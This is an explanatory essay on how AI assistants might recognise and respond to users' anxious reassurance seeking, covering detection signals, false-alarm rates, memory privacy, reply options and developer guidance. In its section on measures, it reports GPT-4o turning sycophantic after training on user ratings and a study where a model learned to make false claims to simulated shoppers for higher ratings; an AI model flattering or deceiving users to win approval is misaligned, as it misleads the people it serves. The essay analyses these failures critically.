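Delegating a task out of fear doesn't always need treatment. A man who dreads telephone calls and has an assistant book his haircuts online loses very little. If he turns down a promotion because the new job involves ringing clients, he loses much more, and he has good reason to find out what happens when he makes a call himself.

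## How could an assistant tell support from help that maintains avoidance?

Clinicians use functional analysis to find out what keeps a problem going, looking at what happens before, during and after a behaviour. For Ruth, the trigger is a draft that looks curt, the behaviour is asking the assistant, and the immediate consequence is relief. The later consequence is that she asks again about the next email. The Academy of CBT suggests that therapists help clients trace this chain by asking what happened to their anxiety after they consulted the AI, what happened the next day, and how long the relief lasted.

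An assistant has only part of this chain, Ruth's question and its own answer. The trigger is missing unless she types it, and she feels the relief at her desk after the conversation ends. What happens next is also missing unless she comes back and describes it. The assistant would therefore have to infer the function of her request mainly from its form, which Thwaites and Freeston thought could only ever be a guide.

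### Signals in the conversation

According to the Saint Louis Behavioral Medicine Institute's handout *Distinguishing Information-Seeking and Reassurance Seeking* (2014), people who want information ask once, accept the answer, tolerate "probably" when nobody can be certain, and stop when they know enough to decide. People who want reassurance repeat the question, argue with the answer or want it rephrased, insist on certainty, and keep going without reaching a conclusion. The handout summarises clinical experience and contains no data.

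Not all of its contrasts apply to chatbots. It notes that reassurance seekers often ask people who aren't qualified to answer, but that could describe anyone who asks a chatbot about a rash. A more useful contrast is that reassurance seekers often ask questions nobody can answer. For example, an assistant can judge whether an email is polite, but it can't know whether the supplier will be in a bad mood when it arrives.

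The table shows how six possible signals might appear in Ruth's conversations, and why each could be harmless in someone else's.

| Signal | How it might appear | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or reworded question | "Does this sound rude?", then "Would you be annoyed to get this?" | The user didn't understand the first answer |
| Rejecting an adequate answer | "But what if he reads it in a hurry?" | The answer overlooked something |
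| Demanding certainty | "Can you promise he won't be offended?" | A mistake would be expensive |
| Urgency | "I need to know right now" | There is a deadline |
| Recurrence across days | A similar email every morning | The user's job is to write such emails |
| Help with tasks once done alone | One-line replies, where she used to ask only about disputes | Her employer has told staff to use the tool |

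Guo and colleagues similarly note that a worried health question may come from someone who has misunderstood a fact or is writing in a second language. Tomasz might ask the same question three times because the assistant called his email "brusque" and he doesn't know the word.

In the interviews by Halldorsson and Salkovskis, nine of the ten people with OCD and nine of the ten with health anxiety said they typically asked for reassurance directly, which may make reassurance seeking easier to detect. But some also disguised their requests, like the woman who called people in to look at her bathroom taps. Ruth could do the same by asking the assistant to "tidy up" an email just to see whether it changed the tone.

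### Can software recognise reassurance seeking in text?

In the most relevant attempt found so far, Wang used GPT-5.4 to sort Reddit posts before any chatbot replied to them. Even an anxious post counted as reassurance seeking only if the writer perceived a threat and did at least one of four things: demanded certainty, persisted despite earlier reassurance, asked for confirmation of a judgement, or described the fear in increasingly catastrophic terms.

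Three annotators also classified 100 of the posts. The model's agreement with each annotator ranged from 0.78 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 between annotators.

GPT-5.4 reported lower confidence when the worry was social. It rated its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 82% of the reassurance-seeking posts about health or safety, 60% of those about decisions, and 52% of those about relationships or self-worth. Wang explains that people writing about relationships often combine a plea for validation with a practical question, such as whether to raise the matter with a partner. Ruth's worry about offending a supplier is one of these harder social cases.

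The agreement shows only that the model and the annotators interpreted the posts in the same way. Nobody asked the posters what they wanted or whether their doubts returned. The posts were also unusually explicit, because Wang found them by searching for phrases such as "please reassure me", which a question like "Does this sound rude?" doesn't contain.

Anxiety may be easier for software to detect than its effect on what people ask. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports high accuracy in identifying anxiety from 13 features of people's posts, including sentiment, references to oneself and text structure. Even a person's first few posts could be enough. But a detector of anxious language could flag an anxious student who only wants a theorem explained and miss Ruth, who can seek reassurance in four neutral words.

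### Four signs, and two people who ask the same thing

Zaboski and colleagues propose four signs that may separate scaffolding from reassurance. Suppose, for example, that Ruth and Tomasz each paste in a routine email and type "Does this sound rude?" Tomasz is taking an English course, and his teacher has suggested he write his own drafts and get one round of comments. Ruth and her new therapist have agreed that she will send routine emails unchecked.

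Zaboski's team give most weight to the stopping rule, or how a person knows when to stop. Scaffolding ends when the task is finished, whereas reassurance ends when the person reaches a certain feeling. Tomasz stops once he knows which phrase to change, but Ruth keeps asking until an answer feels right, which may take one message or six. When one is enough, her conversation looks just like his. The rule can also mislead, because a poet may revise a line until it feels right without being anxious, and someone whose compulsion is to ask exactly three times has a definite stopping point.

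Another sign is whether the help leaves the person to test the outcome they fear, as scaffolding does. Tomasz learns that "you must" sounds harsh, but he still has to send the email to find out how his customer takes it. Ruth wants to be sure how the supplier will react before she sends hers. However, most useful answers remove some doubt, even one about when the chemist closes. An assistant would need to know which doubt the person is afraid of, and it can't tell that from the messages alone because Ruth and Tomasz typed the same words.

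Scaffolding should also produce a skill that transfers to work done without help. Tomasz writes "could you" unprompted the following week. Ruth's emails were already good, so she should have become more willing to send them without help, but she hasn't. This sign takes weeks to appear, and its absence may be harmless. Someone with dyslexia, for example, may reasonably want an assistant to check every email for the rest of their career. The sign can also be falsely reassuring, since Ruth might stop asking only because she has switched to a different chatbot.

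The remaining sign is whether the request serves an agreed plan. Tomasz is following his teacher's suggestion, while Ruth is breaking her agreement with her therapist. Zaboski's team draw a similar contrast between a patient who rehearses a script for resisting a compulsion, which carries out the treatment plan, and one who asks a chatbot whether an exposure exercise is advisable, which seeks a second opinion from something with no stake in their recovery. But an assistant can use this sign only if someone has told it about the plan, and most people who ask about an email have no plan.

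The team say that the signs overlap and should not be used as a checklist, and nobody has tested whether they distinguish the two kinds of help in real cases. The signs were also written for clinicians, who can ask follow-up questions. The interview the team is developing takes 20 to 30 minutes. It records how much a patient uses AI but does not count this towards severity, because heavy use can be entirely practical.

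It also separately rates what AI has made possible, such as starting tasks or writing messages the patient could not otherwise write. A patient can therefore score high on both reassurance and benefit. The team warn that if a course of exposure leaves someone unable to draft an email, it has only replaced one impairment with another. An automatic detector that produced a single score for "unhealthy use" would not distinguish reassurance from benefit.

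### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate detector would often be wrong when it flagged a conversation if reassurance seeking were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of conversations belong to a reassurance habit, and that the detector flags 80% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). No study found so far has measured these figures for an AI assistant in ordinary use.

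Of 10,000 conversations, 200 would then be part of a habit, and the detector would flag 160 of them. It would also flag 490 (5%) of the other 9,800. So 160 of its 650 flags, or about 25%, would be correct.

Requiring a second signal of the same strength before the assistant reacts would make its alarms much more reliable, provided the two signals are independent. The second signal would be present in 80% of the 160 correct alarms, leaving 128, and in 5% of the 490 false ones, leaving about 25. About 84% of the remaining alarms would then be right, but the assistant would miss 72 of the 200 affected conversations instead of 40.

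The result depends heavily on how common the habit is:

| Conversations that belong to a reassurance habit | Alarms that are right, one signal | Alarms that are right, two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 34% |

Wang's collection resembles the top row, because about half of the posts its keyword search found were reassurance seeking. A detector could perform very well on a collection like that, yet most of the messages it flags in ordinary use could be false alarms, because reassurance seeking is rarer when people also ask for things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

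The 84% figure also assumes that the two signals are independent in harmless conversations, so that a harmless conversation that sets off one is no more likely than any other to set off the second. Signals within a single conversation are seldom independent, because one cause can produce several of them. Someone who must submit a tender by noon may repeat a question, reject a vague answer, insist on a definite one and sound desperate, all because of the deadline. An assistant that counted these as four separate pieces of evidence would become very confident in a wrong conclusion.

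If the second signal still confirmed 80% of the correct alarms but also appeared in half of the false ones instead of 5%, 128 correct alarms and 245 false ones would remain. Only about 34% would be correct. The second signal would have added little, and the assistant would miss more people like Ruth.

Pieces of evidence are closer to independent when they are gathered in different ways. The assistant learns more from a question that returns on several days than from three versions of it in five minutes, and the user's own account of why they keep asking adds information that the wording of the questions can't. Even these overlap somewhat, since a person who writes tenders for a living has deadlines every week and may repeat a question each time for that reason.

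### What one conversation leaves out

Much of the information an assistant needs is missing from the text, so reading it more accurately would not solve the problem. For example, an assistant can't tell from Ruth's question whether she has a diagnosis or what she has agreed with her therapist.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) shows how much facts about the user can change a judgement. In the study, an AI model rated the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored the answers about 5 out of 7 when it had no information about the user, but scored the same answers 3 when it was given the circumstances of a highly vulnerable user.

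Adding up to five facts about the user to each question did not close the gap, whether the facts were those that professionals considered most relevant or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The user profiles were hypothetical, and the researchers did not formally check the judge against human ratings, so the exact scores matter less than the direction of the results. The study also concerned harm from following advice, so it applies to reassurance only by analogy.

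Real danger and reassurance seeking can occur together. The teacher in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* has a lump that a doctor needs to see, and she also says that reassurance wears off within minutes. Her message is both a medical question and reassurance seeking, so a detector that could apply only one of those labels would misclassify it.

Disability and illness can also make the distinction difficult. A person with a memory impairment may repeat a question because they have forgotten the answer. Someone with diabetes may ask about their blood sugar several times a day because a nurse told them to. *Safety behaviours or safety precautions* notes that even clinicians can find such cases hard to judge. An assistant would have less information than a clinician.

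People can also seek reassurance in many places. The psychologist Karr, writing for the International OCD Foundation, lists medical websites, Reddit, news sites, location-sharing apps and messaging receipts among the things people check. An assistant might receive one calm question from someone who has already consulted six other sources that evening.

### What memory adds, and what it costs

If the assistant could draw on earlier conversations, it could find that Ruth had asked about her tone on 12 of the last 15 working days. It might also find that she used to ask only about disputes and now asks about one-line replies. This is the most relevant evidence for judging whether asking has become a habit, and no single conversation contains it.

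ChatGPT already does something similar for more serious risks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs into later conversations. They concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so we can't tell how often the system still failed.

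The summaries show that an assistant can recognise some patterns across conversations without keeping everything. They don't cover reassurance seeking, and the case for including it is weaker because missing one of Ruth's email checks does very little harm compared with missing a suicidal person, who could die.

Research on ChatGPT's general memory feature suggests that such records could compromise users' privacy. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request. About half contained psychological information, such as the user's fears or wishes, and 35% of the users had health information in memory. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store such sensitive details unless the user asked.

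Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found similar results in a larger sample of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of their 179,057 conversations contained personal health information, and ChatGPT had created over 95% of memory entries unprompted. The researchers also report that the memory system tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits.

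Both studies counted a memory as unprompted if the user's message contained no phrase such as "remember this", so some of these users may still have welcomed the feature. Both relied on AI models to identify sensitive material. Dash's team found that most memories accurately reflected what people had said, but people may still not want an accurate record kept.

An assistant that keeps records of reassurance seeking could turn a few worried messages about suppliers into a note that Ruth "has social anxiety", a diagnosis she has never received. That note could influence answers about unrelated matters long after she had stopped worrying, and a manager might be able to read it if her firm provided the account. To notice a repeated question, an assistant would need to store only that a similar question came up before, when, and whether it got a clear answer. The company running the assistant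 could delete these records after a few weeks and let users inspect them or turn them off.

### When to ask the user

An assistant can easily get some of the missing facts by asking. Ruth knows whether her deadline is real, what she has agreed with her therapist, and how long she felt better after the last answer. Questions from Zaboski's interview would suit a chat quite well, such as "Once you get an answer, is that usually the end of it?" and "How do you know when to stop?" They address the habit without suggesting a diagnosis.

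If an assistant asked whether a request was part of a reassurance-seeking habit, many users could probably answer. The people in Barkhuff's sample often described their own use of AI as reassurance seeking or as a compulsion, although members of an OCD forum are likely to know these terms better than most people. In the worked example with one signal, three out of four flagged conversations were not part of such a habit. A brief neutral question would take those users a few seconds to answer, whereas an assistant that assumed the habit without asking might withhold an answer they needed.

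Asking works less well when people don't recognise the pattern. Half of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's interviewees with health anxiety couldn't tell reassurance from support, and such a person might sincerely reply that they only want information. Others may be too embarrassed to say. Karr cites research suggesting that people are more likely to seek reassurance online when they feel ashamed or fear judgement. Being asked could also give someone with OCD a new worry, and they might start checking whether each message counts as reassurance seeking.

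In an emergency, the assistant should not delay its answer to ask about habits. It should tell a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, even if he has asked about his heart every night for a month.

For everyday worries, the assistant has a better reason to ask when the same question comes back after a clear answer and nothing in the situation has changed. One anxious message is too little reason, because many harmless conversations contain one. If Ruth pastes in the invoice email again the next morning, the assistant could ask whether anything has happened since yesterday. If she says the supplier has replied angrily, she has a new problem and needs help with it.

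## What should an assistant do when it suspects the pattern?

Even if Ruth tells the assistant that nothing has changed since yesterday, it still has to reply to her question about the invoice email. Zaboski and colleagues suggest several ways for clinicians to help patients break this kind of habit, but note that nobody has evaluated any of them. The comparison below therefore relies on learning theory and research with human helpers.

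### Seven possible replies

| Reply | Her anxiety now | What she could learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer fully each time | Falls quickly | Little about unchecked emails | The habit of asking grows |
| Answer once, then explain why asking again may not help | Falls once | That later doubts can fade without an answer | She may feel lectured |
| Offer emotional support without a verdict | May fall a little | How the supplier reacts, since the question stays open | Useless to someone who needs a fact |
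| Name the pattern and ask about it | May rise | How often she asks, and how long the relief lasts | The assistant may be wrong |
| Help plan a small test of the fear | Rises at first | Whether her prediction comes true | Unsafe if the danger is real |
| Fade help across tasks | Rises a little at each step | That she can manage routine emails, then harder ones | Needs her agreement and some record of past help |
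| Pause or refuse | May rise sharply | Possibly that she can cope, if she doesn't ask elsewhere | She may feel abandoned |

The assistant should answer a first question fully, since most people who ask whether an email sounds rude just want to know. It can also give Ruth an answer she could use again, rather than "It's polite", which covers only this email. For example, "Suppliers get queries like this every week, and yours gives the amount and asks for a corrected invoice" explains what makes a query acceptable, so she can judge the next one by herself.

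When a user asks the same question again and nothing has changed, answering it again would probably do little except calm them for a while. Emotional support looks more promising, because people with OCD expected a weaker urge to ask again when they imagined receiving support than when they imagined receiving reassurance.

Ruth would learn the most from a small test, because it lets her compare what she fears with what happens. She might predict a 70% chance that the supplier will ring her manager by Friday. The assistant can help her write that down and, on Friday, compare it with the supplier's reply. Before then it should avoid adding "I'm sure they won't mind", because that could make a friendly reply less surprising, and she would learn less from it. It should also not offer a softer version of the email, since that invites her to doubt it again.

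Fading suits someone who has agreed to it. The assistant might keep commenting on disputed invoices but leave routine queries to Ruth, and later leave her the smaller disputes too. If she hadn't agreed, an assistant that slowly became less helpful would just seem broken.

Refusing to give reassurance is the riskiest reply to someone who hasn't asked the assistant to refuse. Therapists can sometimes refuse because they have prepared the client. In Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, an OCD therapist describes explaining early on that unwanted thoughts are common, then responding to later requests for reassurance with a joke, such as agreeing that the client is a terrible person. A client who knows the therapist can take this as encouragement, but a stranger asking a chatbot the same question might believe it.

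### One health worry in four messages

Owen, another invented user, writes on Monday evening that he has had a dull ache across his forehead for three days, after working late on a laptop. He asks whether it could be a brain tumour.

He hasn't asked before, so the assistant answers. It explains that an ache like this is far more likely to be a tension headache, and suggests seeing a GP if it gets worse or doesn't go away. It adds that he should call an ambulance if a headache is sudden and very severe, or comes with weakness, confusion or trouble speaking. Those warnings belong in the first answer because he may need them later. A long list of rare diseases would only give him more to check for.

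Twenty minutes later he asks how the assistant can be sure it isn't a tumour. If he wants to know the reasoning, one explanation should be enough. But he has reported no new symptom, and nobody could be completely certain from a written description. The assistant therefore admits that it can't be certain, tells him its advice stands, and asks whether anything has changed. In simulated conversations, replacing one worrying reply made the later replies somewhat less concerning, which is slight evidence for stepping in this early.

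Owen replies that nothing has changed. He says he has asked two other chatbots tonight and keeps checking his pupils in the mirror, and that each answer calms him for about ten minutes. He has now described the pattern himself, so the assistant no longer has to guess. It can acknowledge that he is having a frightening evening, point out that another answer would probably calm him for only about ten minutes too, and suggest a test.

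The test has to be safe. Owen can find out whether he can manage without another answer, but he can't find out whether he has a tumour by ignoring his symptoms. He predicts, with 90% confidence, that he won't sleep unless he asks again. He agrees not to ask about the ache until morning, and to ring his GP if it hasn't gone by Thursday. If any of the emergency signs appear overnight, he should still call an ambulance.

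In the morning he writes that he slept, but that his left hand has gone weak and he keeps muddling his words. He asks whether this is just anxiety. The assistant tells him to call an ambulance at once and doesn't mention reassurance, because these are possible signs of a stroke, whatever he asked earlier. An assistant that had labelled him a reassurance seeker might deflect this question too, and he could die as a result.

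If he had written instead that the ache felt slightly worse when he pressed on it, the assistant could have helped him compare his prediction with the night he actually had, and reminded him about Thursday. Many messages fall between these two. Tingling in both hands, for example, might come from rapid breathing or from something more serious. Overcautious answers can feed health anxiety, but the assistant should still recommend medical help when a symptom is new and could be dangerous, because an unnecessary appointment does far less harm than a missed stroke.

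### Limits that users set for themselves

An assistant doesn't have to guess if the user has told it what to do. Many chatbots accept standing instructions that apply to every conversation. The therapist writing for Sheppard Pratt passes on one that ChatGPT suggested, in which users explain that they have OCD and ask the chatbot to steer them back towards ERP instead of offering "reassurance, certainty, or probability estimates". Users can also make one-off requests, such as asking for help to spot possible compulsions without being told whether the fear is true.

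These instructions have several problems. The therapist warns that ChatGPT may need reminding, because it doesn't always retain details. Zaboski and colleagues add that models follow such instructions imperfectly, and that a distressed person can open a new chat without them. For some patients, repeatedly testing whether the setting still blocks reassurance may become another compulsion. Patients may also have to disclose a diagnosis to a company that could store it in order to use the setting, and the free version may lack the settings they need.

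The wording of the instruction can also cause problems. A ban on all probability estimates would have denied Owen a useful answer to his first question, and a chatbot that applied the ban too rigidly might have mishandled his last one. A safer instruction would allow one answer to each new question and never restrict advice about an emergency.

Patients can also limit their own behaviour, whatever the chatbot does. Zaboski's team suggest a graded plan that a patient and therapist draw up together. At first, the patient asks only one question per worry, without seeking further reassurance or rewording the question to get a more certain answer. The patient then makes minor decisions before consulting the AI, later makes them without consulting it, and then moves on to more important decisions. After each step, they review whether the feared outcome happened and whether the distress was bearable.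 Halfway through such a plan, Ruth would decide for herself that an email was fine and only then ask the assistant.

A one-question limit is easy to understand, but a person can keep to it without changing much. They could spend half an hour perfecting that question. They could also take the next one to a search engine, a forum or a relative, which Zaboski and colleagues advise therapists to plan for.

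Karr recommends that patients who feel the urge to ask set a timer for five minutes, and lengthen the wait as they improve. The delay gives them practice at leaving a doubt unresolved, and the urge may pass before the timer rings. But if Owen always asks when it rings, he may only be learning to wait for reassurance. The waits need to grow until he can leave some questions unasked.

The Sheppard Pratt therapist suggests that people who aren't sure whether they are about to ask out of anxiety pause and consider whether the question feels urgent, whether they want to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling, and whether they feel more distressed than curious. If the answers are mostly yes, the question may be compulsive, and this is a good moment to do something else.

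Zaboski's team think that patients should rely mainly on graded practice and treat the chatbot's settings as an extra, because settings vary between products. Vervliet and Indekeu give another reason to rely on practice, having found that a fear can return when a precaution becomes available again. Ruth might do well while her assistant refuses to reassure her, then relapse when she changes jobs and gets a new assistant. Practising not asking an assistant that would answer may prepare her better, although nobody has compared the two approaches.

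### Should an assistant interfere at all?

Ruth asked whether an email sounded rude. She didn't ask for treatment, and the assistant isn't her therapist. Adults may seek comfort in ways that do them little good in the long run, and they don't usually expect a tool to object. A therapist who withholds reassurance has explained why, and the patient has agreed to it. An assistant that withholds it uninvited imposes the hardest part of a treatment without the rest. It would often do so to people who don't have the problem, since even a fairly accurate detector could be wrong about most of the people it flags.

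OpenAI makes a related argument for restraint in *our approach to the model spec*. It says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. The argument is about society's good rather than the user's own, but it applies fairly well here too, because Ruth might reasonably object to a software company deciding how much comfort she should have.

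However, people caught in the pattern often want to get out of it. Hailey told her therapist about her growing dependence without being asked, and some of Barkhuff's posters called their own questions compulsions. Anyone who writes a standing instruction against reassurance has explicitly asked the assistant to interrupt the pattern. If Ruth would agree when calm that the checking makes her working life worse, an assistant that approves her emails forty times a month is putting a momentary wish ahead of one she holds more firmly. But these examples all come from people who had already concluded that they had a problem, so they can't show what other users would want.

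Much of the disagreement concerns withholding answers. The assistant can tell Ruth that this is her fourth similar email this week, and ask whether another opinion would help, without refusing to give one. If she says she knows and wants one anyway, the assistant should give it, because she has made an informed choice. It doesn't need to raise the subject every time.

The harder case is when a person's own wishes conflict. Suppose Owen has told the assistant not to reassure him, but at two in the morning he orders it to ignore that rule. The assistant could remind him of the rule and let him cancel it starting the next morning, if he chose this delay when he set the rule. In an emergency, the rule would stop applying immediately.

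Withholding help also carries more risk for some people than for others. The American Psychological Association notes in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) that some young people and other vulnerable users may have no other private place to talk, for instance because their home is unsafe. If a chatbot ended the conversation to avoid feeding a habit, they could be left with nobody to talk to. The advisory also describes chatbots as unreliable in crises, so continuing the conversation indefinitely isn't a solution either. An assistant that declines to repeat a verdict should stay in the conversation and, if the person is in danger, help them reach someone who can act.

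Disabled people may need the help that a therapist would ask Ruth to give up. Zaboski and colleagues warn that blunt restrictions can remove support with starting tasks, translating or organising information. Imagine that Ruth's colleague Priya is autistic and customers have complained about her abrupt emails. She asks the assistant about the tone of every email, calmly corrects what it finds, and gets fewer complaints. She asks as often as Ruth does, but if the assistant gradually withdrew its help, the complaints would return and she would gain nothing. This is a strong reason for an assistant to ask before it changes how it helps, and to accept "I need this" as an answer.

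### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI addresses the conflict over paternalism in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It reorganised the Spec in October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec is now based on five values: following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Supporting human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant fails to do this if its help leaves Ruth less willing to trust her own judgement.

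In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the most relevant passage at length. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It warns equally against one that privately decides what a person really wants, because that risks "paternalism or worse". The model should consider how users might respond to information they have overlooked or to a chance to think again, but it shouldn't treat its guess about their eventual decision as one they have already made.

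OpenAI gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the person reflect. Ruth might instead regret how long she spent checking a harmless email, but the same approach would apply. The assistant could mention her repeated checks, but refusing to answer because it expected her to be grateful later would go too far.

The new Spec also covers how a model should use past conversations and memories, where repeated questions show up. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. An assistant following this guidance could notice that Ruth had asked before, but shouldn't conclude that every question she asks is anxious.

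Other parts of the Spec help less here. It says that models shouldn't assume users want a particular view just because they would like to hear it, but Ruth's emails really are polite, so an honest answer still reassures her. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so we can't assume that ChatGPT behaves this way with anxious users.

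Anthropic guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. This difference could matter for reassurance, which is hard to regulate by rule because the same sentence can help Tomasz and hold Ruth back. But a model that relies on its own judgement could also misjudge Ruth, and outsiders would find it harder to identify which instruction it had broken.

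Neither approach shows how often a model gets such cases right. OpenAI has tested its models for emotional reliance since October 2025, but a model could pass that test and still approve Ruth's emails forty times a month, because she isn't emotionally attached to the model.

### Advice from professional bodies

In its November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association tells the public to watch for signs of over-reliance, such as preferring a chatbot to people, hiding their use of it or spending too much time with it, and to seek professional help if this interferes with life, work or safety. Someone who spends every evening with a companion app might recognise these signs in themselves, but Ruth probably wouldn't, because each check takes her a few seconds and she doesn't prefer a chatbot to people.

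Its advice to developers has the same emphasis. It recommends prompts to take breaks, fewer humanlike features, and limits on memory so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. Break prompts might help Owen during a long night of questions, but Ruth would never see one. Limiting memory could even make her problem harder to notice, because an assistant that remembered nothing would answer the same question every morning as if it were new.

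The advice to clinicians fits reassurance seeking better. The American Psychological Association wants clinicians to ask patients about chatbot use and help patients set boundaries on how and when they use it. It also suggests treating AI as a tool for practice. For example, someone with social anxiety might rehearse introductions with a chatbot, but must eventually try them with other people.

Clinicians may need help deciding what to ask. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, the psychiatrist Torous describes sending more than 100 mental health clinicians a scenario about a man with OCD and anxiety who had dropped a useful support group and was talking to a chatbot for several hours a night. Most responded with curiosity, but many didn't ask basic questions about how much and in what pattern he used it. Torous recommends asking patients when and how often they use the chatbot,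 whether they return to the same topics, how they feel afterwards, and what the chatbot has replaced. Clinicians can also ask to see a transcript, which would show how often a worry came back and how the chatbot responded each time.

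## Which measures would show what satisfaction ratings miss?

Developers often judge an assistant's replies by asking users to rate them. Ruth would give "It's polite, send it" five stars because she rates it while her relief is fresh. If the reply also keeps her fear going, she will return tomorrow with another email and give the same rating. The company would see high ratings and growing use, and could reasonably conclude that the assistant was helping her.

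### Four weeks with two assistants

Suppose that two equally large groups of people as anxious as Ruth each use a different assistant for four weeks. Assistant A gives a warm, definite verdict every time. Assistant B answers once, then offers support or helps the user plan a small test of the fear. These invented figures are averages per user:

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | Which looks better |
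|---|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 5 | 4.8 | 3.9 | A |
| Total reassurance episodes | 44 | 26 | A, if use counts as success |
| Episodes in each week | 10, 10, 12, 12 | 10, 8, 5, 3 | B |
| Change from first week to last | Up 20% | Down 70% | B |
| Average gap between episodes in the last week | 14 hours | 56 hours | B |

Ratings also influence how models behave. In reinforcement learning, a company has a model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the scores came only from these users' ratings, training would favour A's style. Many of B's successes would be missing from the data, because someone who sent an email without asking B would leave no rating. In the last week, A's users would supply 12 of every 15 ratings.

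Ratings can have too much influence even when companies use other signals too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released that April, whose training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and validated their doubts. Users who tried it before the release liked it, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users, released the update, and began withdrawing it three days later. It thinks the ratings probably contributed to the problem, along with other changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

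Training on people's preferences doesn't always make a model worse in this way. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer and supplies scores for training. They wrote 360 conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over the user's judgement or confirm a false belief, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This barely changed how common such replies were. The preference model had been trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may be why it didn't make the problem worse, but this wasn't enough to reduce it much.

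Counting visits has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. But the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. If everyone in the example still asked at least once a week, weekly returns would be equal for A and B, while daily returns would probably favour A. A count of returning users would include both Tomasz, who might come back because the assistant is good at spreadsheets, and Ruth, who might come back because an unchecked email still frightens her.

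### Would a later rating be better?

Ratings could be collected after the user has seen the consequences of the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with small models that advised simulated shoppers. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, their ratings rose during training but the purchases suited them less and less. The model had learned to make false claims, such as telling someone who wanted an 8K television that a lower-resolution set met the requirement. When the shoppers saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice, training improved both their satisfaction and their purchases. A study with human participants also favoured the model trained this way.

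A shopper can discover a false claim about a television by using it. Ruth, however, gets a friendly reply from her supplier whether or not she needed the check, and she may credit the check for it. She could therefore rate assistant A as highly on Friday as she did on Monday. A later rating would be more informative if she had sent some emails unchecked in the meantime.

People can also come to like an assistant less while growing more attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a model that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. They initially rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points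 by the twentieth session.

The friendlier versions also left people sadder when conversations ended. Across all the versions, 23% of participants grew sadder at parting over the month while liking the AI less. Some would fit this pattern by chance, but the pattern was more common with the friendlier versions. The figures don't apply directly to Ruth, because reassurance isn't the same as friendliness, but they suggest that a falling rating wouldn't prove she had stopped depending on the assistant.

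### Relief that lasts, and relief that doesn't

Research on doctors' reassurance shows why researchers need to measure anxiety more than once. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* (Stark, Kiely and colleagues, 2004) followed 95 people whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. Patients reported their anxiety before an appointment, straight afterwards, a week later and before the next appointment. Their anxiety fell straight after the first appointment, whatever kind of reassurance the doctor gave, but had returned to its original level by the next one.

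Differences between kinds of reassurance appeared only in the later measurements, so a study that ended when patients left the clinic would have missed them. Among the most anxious patients, unprompted remarks such as "you look well" were associated with a later rise in anxiety. However, the researchers did not assign doctors to say different things, so the remarks may not have caused the rise. Anxiety's return to its original level may partly reflect nerves about the next appointment, since patients were also waiting for an appointment when they gave their first ratings.

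Some reassurance does last. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* describes a study by Petrie and colleagues of people having tests for chest pain. Those who discussed beforehand what a normal result would mean felt more reassured afterwards than those who received a pamphlet or neither, and the difference remained a month later. In *Satisfaction is not all*, an interview study of GP visits, some patients had almost forgotten a worry once the doctor had ruled out its cause. A 73-year-old man had feared he would need a pacemaker until his doctor told him he didn't.

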